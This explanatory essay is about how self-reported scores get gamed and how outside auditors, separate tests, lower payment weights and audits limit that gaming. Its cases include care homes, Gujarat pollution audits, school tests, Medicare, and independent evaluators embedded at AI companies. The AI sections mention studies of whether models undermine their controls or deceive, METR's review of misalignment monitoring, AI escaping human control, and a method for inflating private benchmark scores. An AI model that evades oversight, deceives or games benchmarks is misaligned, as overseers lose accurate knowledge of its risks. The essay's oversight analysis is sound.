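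There is less evidence of what companies actually do. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. The report is evidence of commercial pressure, but it does not show that the test results were wrong.

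Developers have good reasons to do much of this testing themselves. They can examine a model during training, when faults are easier to fix, and can try versions without the usual safeguards. They know which data and tools a model has used, and can keep dangerous details secret. An independent test is not necessarily more accurate, since an outsider with a week's access to the finished product may miss an ability that the developer's staff would find. Developers also have reasons to find faults, since a harmful product can bring lawsuits and drive away customers. Much of what is known about the goblin references and OpenAI's use of thumbs ratings comes from the company's own accounts.

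Some developers now let outside assessors work inside the company, which could give people employed elsewhere the access that staff have. Without such an arrangement, readers of a company's safety report usually can't tell how many tests the company ran or which ones the report leaves out.

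## Having someone else do the measuring

An outside assessor can help when a care home scores its own residents or an AI company tests its own models, but much depends on the terms of the job. Suppose the agency that subsidises Mrs Ellis's home tells it to have a nurse from another firm fill in the form. The home picks the nurse from a list, pays her $150 a visit and can pick someone else next year. Although she has never worked for the home, she will probably lose its business if she gives Mrs Ellis 2 points for walking when other nurses on the list would give 3.

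### Five ways to influence an assessor

The home in this example can choose the assessor, pay her and dismiss her. The choice alone can distort the scores, because the home can pick a nurse known for scoring generously without ever discussing scores with her. A very low fee can also distort them, even if it doesn't depend on the result, because it leaves no time for a proper examination. The threat of dismissal puts pressure on any assessor who hopes to be hired again.

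The home also controls when the nurse can visit. Mrs Ellis walks better in the morning, so she seems fitter to a nurse who comes at ten than to one who comes at seven in the evening. Finally, if the home may withhold any score it considers too low, the agency receives only the higher ones, which will mislead it even if every nurse scored honestly.

Independence reduces m, the ease of manipulation in Frankel and Kartik's formula. It doesn't reduce the home's stakes, since a higher score still brings in the same money. With stakes of 1 and both variances at 1, the score was 50% informative when m was 1. If m falls to 0.2, the score becomes 96% informative. If the nurse relies on the home for work, m barely falls.

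### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on these terms comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there that could pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant hires and pays its own auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator.

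A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years running, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. Despite these strict rules, some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported. Auditors and plants said that a report sold for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), while taking the samples and having a laboratory analyse them cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant.

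Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator. It covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, a random half of which came under new rules. The researchers randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineers from technical colleges, who never audited such plants, visited unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

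Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some plants audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors or affecting their pay. For particles in chimney gas, the auditors had reported 93% of plants within the legal limit, but the engineers found only 41% within it. The auditors had placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% in the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

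The new rules reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Under the old rules, auditors' readings had averaged 0.30 standard deviations below the engineers', and the new rules closed nearly 70% of that gap. Some false reporting continued, as auditors under the new rules still put 39% of particle readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the repeats.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. The difference was roughly 27 milligrams per litre for biochemical oxygen demand, which indicates how much oxygen the waste will use up in a river and has a legal limit of 30. The improvement therefore did not depend on attracting more honest firms.

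Plants knew when the auditor was coming, while the engineers arrived unannounced. A plant could have run its filters properly on audit day, so some of the gap between the two sets of readings may have reflected a real difference in pollution. But plants under the new rules had the same advance notice of audits, and the gap in their readings was much smaller.

### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at plants in both groups. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average where the new rules had applied. Almost all of the improvement was in waste water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules accounted for part of the difference, which shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings.

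The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and many of them were still over the limit afterwards. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 1.5 times over the limit. With a more lenient regulator, the same reform might have produced accurate readings without reducing pollution.

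Duflo and colleagues estimate the cost at about $1,300 a plant, including the plants' spending on pollution control, and the benefit at about $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that over a longer period the engineers doing the repeat checks might start colluding with the auditors.

### Why the trial cannot say which part worked

The changes were introduced together, and 473 plants were too few to test each change separately. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that some of them would work alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, despite the repeat checks. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the laboratory work, and without checks an auditor could keep a higher fee and still not do that work.

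The bonus for accuracy started a year after the other changes, which gives some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules had been falling, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants when the bonus began. The researchers take this as a sign that the money itself made a difference. However, the timing was not randomized, and the researchers had also shown each auditor how accurate the first year's readings were, in order to explain the bonus, so the feedback may have helped too.

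The trial stopped plants from choosing, paying or dismissing their auditors, but it did less to ensure that auditors had access to the plants. In a given year, about three in ten plants under either set of rules filed no audit, some because they had closed or claimed to be exempt.

### Outside assessors in Australian care homes

Australia made a similar change for a whole industry in October 2022, after care homes had for years raised their income by scoring their own residents. Clinicians from outside the home now place each permanent resident in a payment class under the Australian National Aged Care Classification, or AN-ACC. The home makes a separate assessment to plan the resident's care.

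Researchers at the University of Wollongong designed the system. In *The AN-ACC assessment model*, Westera, Snoek and colleagues (2019) argue that funding and care planning need fundamentally different assessments. The funding assessment needs to capture only what drives the cost of care, and a clinician who has never met the resident must be able to complete it, whereas a care plan needs people who know the resident well. Under the old system, homes often used the same information for both.

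The researchers consulted more than 30 clinicians and other experts, who named frailty, mobility, memory, behaviour and admission for end-of-life care among the main causes of cost. The experts agreed that a diagnosis alone does not make a resident expensive. A home therefore can't raise its payment just by finding another disease in the file, as an American insurer can. Westera and colleagues recommended registered nurses, physiotherapists and occupational therapists as assessors because their training covers how people move and manage everyday tasks.

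*AN-ACC* (Eagar, McNamee and colleagues, 2019) sorts residents into 13 classes, based on assessments of 1,877 residents in 30 homes and records that 1,600 staff kept of how they spent their time. The classes explained 50% of the variation in the cost of individual care, and the most expensive class cost five times as much as the cheapest. About half of staff time went on care that all residents share, so the designers recommended a fixed daily payment for shared care and a second payment that varies with the resident's class.

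The 50% figure is encouraging, but it comes from the data that the researchers used to create the classes, and a classification usually fits new residents less well. Outside assessors carried out about 5,000 trial assessments in around 100 homes, which is good evidence that they can do the work. Because no money depended on the results, the trial doesn't show how accurate the classes remain once homes gain from a higher one. Unlike Gujarat, Australia had no comparison group under the old rules, because it changed the whole system at once.

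### Homes decide when to ask again

The home no longer fills in the form, but it still decides when to request a new assessment. The designers recommended reassessing residents "whose care needs increase". A home has much more reason to report that a resident has become frailer than that one has recovered.

Suppose a home has 100 residents who each need one unit of care a day. A year later, 20 of them need 1.3 units, 20 need 0.7 and the rest have not changed, so the average is still 1. If the home requests new assessments only for those who got worse, its recorded average rises to 1.06. The agency then pays for 6% more care than the residents need, even though every assessor was accurate.

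Disputes can have the same effect. Honest assessors might put one resident in ten a class too low and another one in ten a class too high. If the home challenges only the low results, and reassessment corrects them all, the remaining errors all favour the home.

The scale of repeat assessment is large. The Australian Department of Health's *Residential Aged Care Funding Assessments Dashboard* (2026) gives these totals up to 1 July 2026:

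| Type of assessment | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 251,742 | 36% |
| Reclassification, when needs may have changed | 393,204 | 56% |
| Reconsideration of an earlier decision | 57,784 | 8% |
| Total | 702,730 | 100% |

These figures are compatible with gaming but don't prove it. People in care homes tend to get frailer, and each has only one initial assessment, however long they stay. At June 2026's rate of 8,551 a month, there would be about 103,000 reclassifications a year among roughly 200,000 residents, or about one for every two people. Ordinary decline could account for that rate in a population this old.

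Reconsiderations rose from about 5% of assessments in the second quarter of 2023 to about 10% by the end of 2024, and have stayed there. Homes may have learned that challenging a decision is worthwhile, or assessors may have made mistakes that deserved a challenge. The department would need to compare how many challenges succeeded to tell which. For reclassifications, it could send assessors to a random sample of residents whose homes had not asked for one. If many had improved, the recorded classes would be too high on average.

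### One class for money and staff time

The government still uses the AN-ACC class for two purposes, to set a home's funding and to set the minutes of care it must provide. This can reduce the incentive to seek a higher class, because the home has to spend some of the extra money on extra care. A home that can't find enough nurses might even put off a justified request for a higher class, since it would raise a care target the home is already missing. The recorded class would then understate the resident's needs.

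From the start, Eagar and colleagues proposed the classification as a tool for discussing staffing levels, setting payments and measuring how residents fare. Measuring how residents fare could give homes another reason to want residents placed in a high class on arrival, as the American nursing home form does.

Outside assessment also takes time. The department reports that 91% of assessments take up to 28 days, 8% take 29 to 56 days, and 1% take longer. A nurse who works in the home could complete a form the same afternoon. Four weeks may not matter for someone who is slowly losing her balance, but it is a long time for someone who has just had a stroke and whose official class still reflects her condition before it.

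The work needs a large staff of clinicians. If each of the 14,890 assessments in June 2026 took two hours (an invented figure), including travel and paperwork, the total would be nearly 30,000 hours, or about 200 people working full time that month. Remote homes cost more to reach. But homes no longer need to pay specialists to prepare claims, although they may still pay for advice on when to request a reassessment.

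### Outsiders inside AI companies

AI companies have recently begun to let in outside assessors. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, would get employee-level access. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

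METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic has given up the right to block them. Anthropic can still require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may tell the public what kind of information was removed and whether METR considers the removal justified. Anthropic also works with other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives them less access and more limited rights to publish.

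OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works on an agreed subject for a limited period. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), for example, describes plans for its six-person team to spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls placed on them. Transluce's team has six weeks to review how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

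The table compares these terms with those of a critical review that METR published on 20 October, under an older agreement with Anthropic.

| | METR's review of 20 October | METR staff at Anthropic, October terms | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the assessor | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Access | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Similar to the company's own risk team | Agreed subjects, for a limited period |
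| Redaction | Anthropic could remove anything | Narrow categories fixed in advance | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Publication | Anthropic could veto it | No veto | Assessors publish, but OpenAI can request a delay |

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised access like an employee's, but the company's terms are weaker. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than what he promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but agrees that it has not kept the promise.

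EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that in early December, Apollo Research said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that Apollo might therefore be unable to reach a conclusion. The agreement does allow Apollo to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Without that right, readers might be reassured by a report of no problems when the assessors had not seen enough to find any.

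### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic argued in its August *Risk Report* (2026) that there was little risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low. But they thought this was mainly because the models could not yet do enough harm, and gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

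Anthropic could have vetoed this review or removed any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments, none of them to its conclusions. This is good evidence that METR will criticise Anthropic and that Anthropic will sometimes allow the criticism to be published. It is weaker evidence about whether the review's terms are adequate, because companies that care about their reputation may tolerate a critical review that finds the overall risk is low, but not one that reaches a worse verdict.

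A later study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research was a harder test of the redaction rules. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, conducting about fifteen interviews and examining internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

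METR explains in a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the review. That right was broader than the narrow categories announced in October, perhaps because the work had begun in August. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether its own findings relied on it, but could not show readers what was removed.

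A committee of the British Parliament then asked Anthropic the reason for the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to hand over the full report because the information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic's reason may be sound, since publishing a method for building models faster could increase the risk that METR was assessing. But the committee must still take METR's word for the result, so it needs to know how independent METR is.

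### Who pays, and who can end the arrangement

Anthropic does not pay METR for this work. METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees and is funded by individuals, charities and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Anthropic did give METR free use of its AI for the eleven-week study, and METR used it mostly to analyse data. METR is therefore in a better position on pay than the auditors in Gujarat were under the old rules.

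OpenAI's assessors could have financial ties to the company beyond assessment fees. Apollo Research and Transluce also offer software for monitoring or studying AI agents. If a developer buys that software, the assessor could lose a sale by publishing an unwelcome finding, even if it charged nothing for the assessment. Readers would therefore need to know about both assessment fees and software purchases.

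The companies still choose their outside assessors and can dismiss them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic compares its assessors to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners, whereas METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it.

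Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms, which improved access and publication. The objection about authority still applies to a voluntary arrangement. A government could answer that objection by choosing the assessors and paying them from a levy on all developers, much as Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors from a central pool. But very few people know how to assess these models, and many of them have worked with the companies or have friends there. Random assignment from such a short list would increase independence less than it did among the dozens of audit firms in Gujarat.

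Using one assessor for several companies also makes it easier to compare them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each of which gave access to its most capable internal models. If METR is equally lenient or equally strict with all four, its findings can still show which company has the largest problem, just as one nurse's scores can be used to rank the residents on a corridor.

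Making assessors independent also doesn't give them a method of measurement. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled ways to test whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims precise enough for an auditor to check. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish more of their evidence, so that other researchers can argue about what it means and develop better tests. Two honest assessors of the same AI model may disagree about what to measure, whereas in Gujarat a second engineer could return to the same chimney within days, use the same equipment and compare the result with a legal limit.

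## Separate tests, weaker payment links and audits

An independent assessor still has to use the agency's form, and the home still gains from every extra point. The agency can also change the form, pay less for each point, or make exaggeration more expensive. For schools, the economist Derek Neal proposes replacing one test with two.

### One test for pupils and another for teachers

Testing bodies have to reuse some questions to compare one year's pupils with the next year's. Neal (2013), in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives*, reports that they often reuse a fifth or more of the previous year's test. Specialists advise them to choose repeated questions that together form a miniature version of the whole test. This makes comparisons between years more accurate, but it also makes last year's test excellent coaching material.

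Teachers could coach for the test even if it repeated very few questions. Testing bodies try out new questions on pupils and tend to keep those that pupils who are better at mathematics are more likely to answer correctly. When a style of question passes this check, the writers produce more in the same style. They also follow written guidelines, so the 2017 paper covers the curriculum in much the same way as the 2015 one. Teachers and coaching companies can work out the guidelines from old papers.

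Neal would keep a test of this kind to track achievement, with nothing at stake for teachers. Officials would judge teachers by a second test, with new questions every year in varied formats and no trial run. Officials could not use its marks to tell whether this year's pupils know more than last year's, but they would only need to rank the pupils who took it.

Neal and Gadi Barlevy developed a way to turn those ranks into a measure of teaching. Officials group pupils who started at a similar level, then rank the pupils within each group by their final results. Suppose three of Ms Khan's pupils finish ahead of 70%, 55% and 40% of comparable pupils elsewhere. Their average is 55%, slightly better than the 50% expected of an average teacher. If the test is unusually hard, everybody's marks fall but the ranks stay much the same.

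An unpredictable test will probably measure each pupil less reliably. This matters less for judging a teacher, because errors partly cancel across a class. If the errors of 25 pupils are unrelated, the typical error in the class average is a fifth of that in a single pupil's score.

The economist Eric Hanushek suggested drawing each year's test at random from a bank of questions so large that pupils could not memorise the answers. Neal replies that this works only if the questions also vary in style. If question writers follow the usual guidelines and keep only questions that pass the usual checks, coaching companies will soon learn the style.

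### What happened when an accountancy exam changed

An American accountancy exam provides some evidence that people can coach for a format. The exam, which requires candidates to pass four papers, including one on regulation, moved to computers in 2004, with simulations and questions whose difficulty adapted to the candidate. Its owner said the standard was constant and that a higher pass rate simply meant better-prepared candidates.

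The pass rate on the regulation paper rose from just over 40% in 2005 to over 50% in 2010. In 2011 the owner changed the computer format without significantly changing what the paper covered. The pass rate fell by more than a tenth that year, then partly recovered in 2012. Neal thinks the most likely explanation is that coaching companies had learned the old format and then had to learn the new one. One of them advertised that its software "mirrored exactly the new exam's functionality".

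This is suggestive evidence, since a sudden decline in accountancy teaching is unlikely and the number of candidates was too large for chance to explain the fall. But no comparison group kept the old format. The changes to the exam had been public for more than a year, so stronger candidates may have hurried to take it before 2011. An unfamiliar screen may also have held back people who knew the law well, in which case the 2011 results understated their knowledge. On the other three papers, the content changed too, and the falls in pass rates ranged from less than 1% to about 5%.

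The same dip may be common in schools. The Shanker Institute's *So Many Purposes, So Few Tests*, a comment on the proposal, says scores often drop sharply in the first year of a new test and then rise as teachers become familiar with it.

Neal also reviewed studies in which one test of a subject had consequences for teachers and another did not. Scores on the first test typically rose, while scores on the second rose much more slowly or not at all. He accepts that this doesn't prove coaching, because two tests never cover exactly the same material.

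An exam used only to select people can still work when candidates are coached. If nearly all candidates for an accounting exam take similar courses, the best accountants may still score highest, and each candidate pays for the course once. Coaching by teachers, however, uses up class time every year.

### What it would take to run both

Neal does not estimate the cost of two systems. The tracking test could be fairly cheap, because a state doesn't have to test every pupil to estimate the average score. A random sample of 2,500 pupils gives a standard error of 0.02 standard deviations, so a state with 100,000 pupils in a year group could test one in forty. It would need to test more pupils if it sampled whole classes, since classmates tend to have similar scores. Parents of the other 97,500 pupils may want a result but would not get one.

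The test used to judge teachers would have to cover all their pupils, and test writers would need new questions and formats each year. Pupils might also have little reason to try. A reader of the Shanker Institute's article imagined telling children that the test doesn't count for them but will be used to judge their teacher, so they should try hard only if they like her.

Ranking also has drawbacks. If all teachers improve equally, their ranks do not change, so only the tracking test can detect the improvement. Teachers who compete have less reason to share good lessons with each other, although officials can reduce this problem by comparing teachers in different schools. Neither test measures social and emotional development, for which Neal suggests classroom observation and inspections.

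### Private tests for AI models

People who compare AI models face the same conflict. They want this month's model to answer the same questions as last year's, but after a year in public, those questions may have entered training data. Developers may also have written thousands of practice questions in the same style. A private test prevents much of this, but it becomes less informative each time a developer sees a score from it.

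Suppose a private test has 500 yes-or-no questions and its owner tells developers only their total score. A developer submits 100 sheets of random answers. By luck, about half score slightly above 50% and the rest slightly below. The developer reverses every answer on the low-scoring sheets, then combines all the sheets by taking the most common answer to each question. The combined sheet should score about 64%, although the developer has not read any of the questions. On 500 new questions, the same method of guessing would score about 50%.

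A real developer is unlikely to do this on purpose, but trying many small changes to a model and keeping those that raise the score has a similar effect. With only 20 random sheets, the combined score would be about 56%, so limiting the number of attempts helps. The owner can also round the scores, or hold back a set of questions for a single final test.

Questions can leak even without repeated attempts. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the test's owner has to send the questions there. A contract can forbid the developer from keeping them, but outsiders can't easily check whether it complies. With an open-weight model, the test's owner can run the test on its own machines.

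Replacing the questions solves both problems but again makes it hard to compare results from different years. AI evaluators have an advantage over schools here, because they can give the new questions to saved copies of old models as well as to new ones, while a school can't test last year's fifth-graders as they were a year ago. This works only while the old models remain available, which for closed models depends on the developer.

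Saved models also help separate familiarity from difficulty. Suppose a new model scores 80% on an old test and 65% on fresh questions. An older model, finished before anyone wrote either set, scores 50% and 45%. If the fresh questions are harder by about the same amount for both models, difficulty explains 5 points of the new model's 15-point drop, and familiarity explains the other 10.

The public comparisons from 2025 are harder to interpret. OpenAI's o3 did much worse on FrontierMath in Epoch AI's test than in the company's own, but too much else differed between the two tests to isolate the effect of familiarity. Singh and colleagues' experiment with Arena data gives a better idea of how much familiarity can raise scores. But they deliberately trained on very similar material, so the gain of 26 percentage points is more useful as a warning than as an estimate of how much typical published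 scores are inflated.

### Paying less for each point

An agency with only one form can still choose how much to pay per point. Frankel and Kartik show that it should commit to paying less than the data seem to justify.

Suppose the agency wants each home's payment to match the true average need of its residents, η. To keep the algebra short, measure needs, gaming ability, scores and payments as differences from their national averages. If the agency pays β for each point, then β is also the home's stakes. With m = 1, the home reports x = η + βγ and receives βx, so the error in its payment is

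βx − η = β²γ − (1 − β)η

The first term is gaming that the agency pays for, and the second is real need that it fails to pay for. If both variances are 1 and gaming ability is unrelated to need, the expected squared error is

L(β) = (1 − β)² + β⁴

Suppose the agency starts with forms that homes filled in before any money depended on them. On those forms, one point of score corresponds to one point of need, so the agency sets β at 1. The homes then start gaming, and the expected squared error is 1. The error would have been the same if the agency had ignored the forms and paid every home the same amount.

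When its analysts examine the new forms, they find that each point now predicts only half a point of need. In general it predicts 1/(1 + β²) points. They cut β to 0.5, the homes game less, and a point on the next set of forms predicts 0.8 points of need. They raise β to 0.8, which brings more gaming, and so on. The weight eventually settles where it equals what the data justify:

β = 1/(1 + β²), which gives β ≈ 0.68

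This weight is self-consistent, since the analysts no longer see a reason to change it. But it is not the weight that minimises the error. L(β) is lowest where its slope is zero:

4β³ = 2(1 − β), which gives β ≈ 0.59

| Weight β | Error from unpaid need | Error from paying for gaming | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.063 | 0.313 |
| 0.59 | 0.168 | 0.121 | 0.289 |
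| 0.68 | 0.101 | 0.217 | 0.318 |
| 1 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A weight of 0.68 makes the best use of the scores the agency has, so lowering it slightly hardly worsens that use. But a slightly lower weight also reduces gaming and makes the scores more accurate. The agency should keep lowering the weight until the loss from using the scores less well would offset the benefit of more accurate scores for any further cut.

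The improvement is modest in this example. If true averages have a standard deviation of five points on the form, the typical error falls from about 2.8 points to 2.7. At full weight the error would be 5 points, so most of the benefit comes from recognising that homes game at all. When need and gaming ability are unrelated, the best weight is never more than about 21% below the self-consistent one.

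The gain can be much larger when the homes with the fittest residents game the most. Frankel and Kartik describe an extreme case in which the self-consistent weight is hardly better than ignoring the scores, while the best weight produces almost no error. But their advice reverses if the decision maker also values gaming ability enough, as a university might. With m = 1 and no correlation, this happens once gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the decision maker wants to match.

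When a score has several parts, the parts that are easier to manipulate can be given less weight. Frankel and Kartik suggest that lenders should rely relatively more on the length of a borrower's credit history and less on how much credit the borrower is using now, if the history is harder to manipulate. Medicare's V28 model similarly dropped codes that seemed especially easy to use strategically.

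### Why an agency may not keep its promise

Once homes have sent in forms under a weight of 0.59, each reported point predicts 0.74 points of need. An official could then reduce that year's error from 0.289 to 0.258 by paying 0.74 per point. But homes would learn to expect this and add more points the next year, and the weight would drift back towards 0.68. To prevent this, the agency has to leave useful information unused every year, even though its analysts can show that using it would make that year's payments more accurate.

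Homes with very frail residents would also object, with good reason. If a home's true need is 10 points above average and its gaming ability is average, it receives payment for only 5.9 of those points under a weight of 0.59. The home might respond by turning away the frailest applicants. The model doesn't include this response, and the harm from it could outweigh the small gain in accuracy.

A bank that deliberately underuses credit scores will lose good borrowers to banks that don't, and a single college has little influence on how much pupils prepare for admission tests. Frankel and Kartik therefore expect competitive markets to settle on the self-consistent weight, and see a possible case for government intervention.

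Two public agencies that use the same form can make each other's payments less accurate. Suppose a second agency also wants its payments to match need. If both pay β per point, homes add 2βγ, and the self-consistent weight for each agency falls to 0.5. The expected squared error in each agency's payments rises from 0.318 to 0.5. They could reduce it to 0.46 by agreeing to pay about 0.42 per point, but each would then be tempted to pay more, because the other would bear part of the error from the extra gaming.

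A law can make a weaker link between a measure and payment harder to undo. Congress requires a cut of at least 5.9% to private insurers' risk scores to offset heavier coding, and this minimum cut also makes each diagnosis worth 5.9% less. A larger change may be coming for quality scores. Parduhn (2026), in *CMS proposes $100B cut to Medicare Advantage star ratings pay*, reports that the Medicare agency proposed in November 2026 to cut $100 billion from payments tied to insurers' star ratings, and expects lawsuits. A smaller bonus should reduce gaming of the ratings, but it would also give insurers less reason to improve the care that the ratings measure.

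### When a better measure leads to more gaming

Making a score harder to game can increase gaming, as Gans and Kominers found for scores that set a price. For example, suppose employers see a score that equals a worker's true quality plus λ (lambda) times how well the worker presents the results. Quality and presentation each have a variance of 1 and are unrelated. Employers pay for expected quality, so each extra point raises pay by 1/(1 + λ²). If the cost of effort rises with its square, the worker puts λ/(1 + λ²) units of effort into presentation.

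If a fixed number of jobs go to the workers with the highest scores, employers' trust in the score no longer matters, because trusting every score more doesn't change anybody's rank. The value of an extra point depends on how many rivals it overtakes, and it overtakes fewer when scores are widely spread. Effort is then proportional to λ/√(1 + λ²).

| Weight of presentation, λ | Value of a point when pay follows the score | Gaming effort when pay follows the score | Gaming effort when rank decides |
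|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Only changes down each column are meaningful, because the size of the prize for rank is arbitrary. When pay follows the score, reducing λ from 3 to 1 raises gaming from 0.30 to 0.50, because employers pay five times as much for each point. Gaming falls only if the measure improves further. When rank decides the prize, every improvement in the measure reduces gaming.

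More gaming doesn't always lead to worse decisions. In this example, the score becomes more accurate at every step, even as workers spend more effort on presentation. Gans and Kominers also find conditions under which gaming helps sort people correctly, and under which a perfect measure would sort them less well than an imperfect one.

The practical lesson for an agency with a bad form is to improve the form without immediately paying more per point. If employers in the example had kept the value of a point at 0.10, reducing λ from 3 to 1 would have cut gaming from 0.30 to 0.10. The result for ranks also favours Neal's test for teachers, as long as the teachers compete for a fixed number of bonuses.

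### When an audit makes exaggeration unprofitable

An agency can leave the form and the payment alone and check some of the entries. Suppose a false diagnosis brings an insurer G dollars, auditors find it with probability p, and the insurer then repays G and pays a fine F. Its expected profit is

G − p(G + F)

Without a fine, the insurer profits whenever the chance of discovery, p, is below 1, because at worst it gives the money back. To remove the profit, the fine has to be at least G(1 − p)/p, where G is what the diagnosis is worth to the insurer. For a diagnosis worth $2,000 and a 5% chance of discovery, that is $38,000.

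A delay makes repayment even cheaper. If the insurer repays $2,000 after six years without interest, and could earn 5% a year on the money, the repayment costs about $1,490 in today's terms.

When the facts are uncertain, very large fines can discourage insurers from reporting real diagnoses. With a fine of $78,000 and the same 5% chance of an audit, an insurer loses money on average by reporting a diagnosis worth $2,000 if auditors are more than 50% likely to reject it. Some of those patients will have the disease, so if insurers leave out these diagnoses, the records will understate illness, which misleads doctors and researchers just as exaggeration does.

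Medicare can raise the cost of exaggeration without a fine by extrapolating, or applying the error rate in a sample to all of an insurer's members. Suppose an insurer has 50,000 members and has reported a false diagnosis worth $2,000 for 2,500 of them, a gain of $5 million. Auditors check 200 members at random and find 10 false diagnoses. The insurer owes $20,000 if it repays only for those 10, but $5 million if the auditors extrapolate the 5% error rate.

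Extrapolation makes the bill depend partly on luck. A random sample of 200 could easily contain 4 false diagnoses or 16, which would make the bill $2 million or $8 million. The agency could check more members or claim only the lower end of the plausible range. It must also choose the sample at random. Auditors who pick suspicious records will recover more money per record, but they can't apply the error rate they find to the other members.

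Even a perfect audit with extrapolation recovers only the gain, and only from the insurers audited. If the agency audits one contract in ten, an insurer that gains $5 million can expect to repay $500,000 on average. The share of contracts audited therefore matters as much as the audit method.

### Medicare's audits of private insurers

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs a programme called Risk Adjustment Data Validation (RADV), which checks whether patients' medical records support the diagnoses that private insurers report. AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Releases Update on Medicare Advantage RADV Audit Plans* cites federal estimates that unsupported diagnoses lead to about $17 billion in overpayments a year. This figure overlaps with the $22 billion that MedPAC attributes to coding, so the two shouldn't be added together. MedPAC's figure also includes accurate diagnoses that traditional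 Medicare would not have recorded, and these pass an audit.

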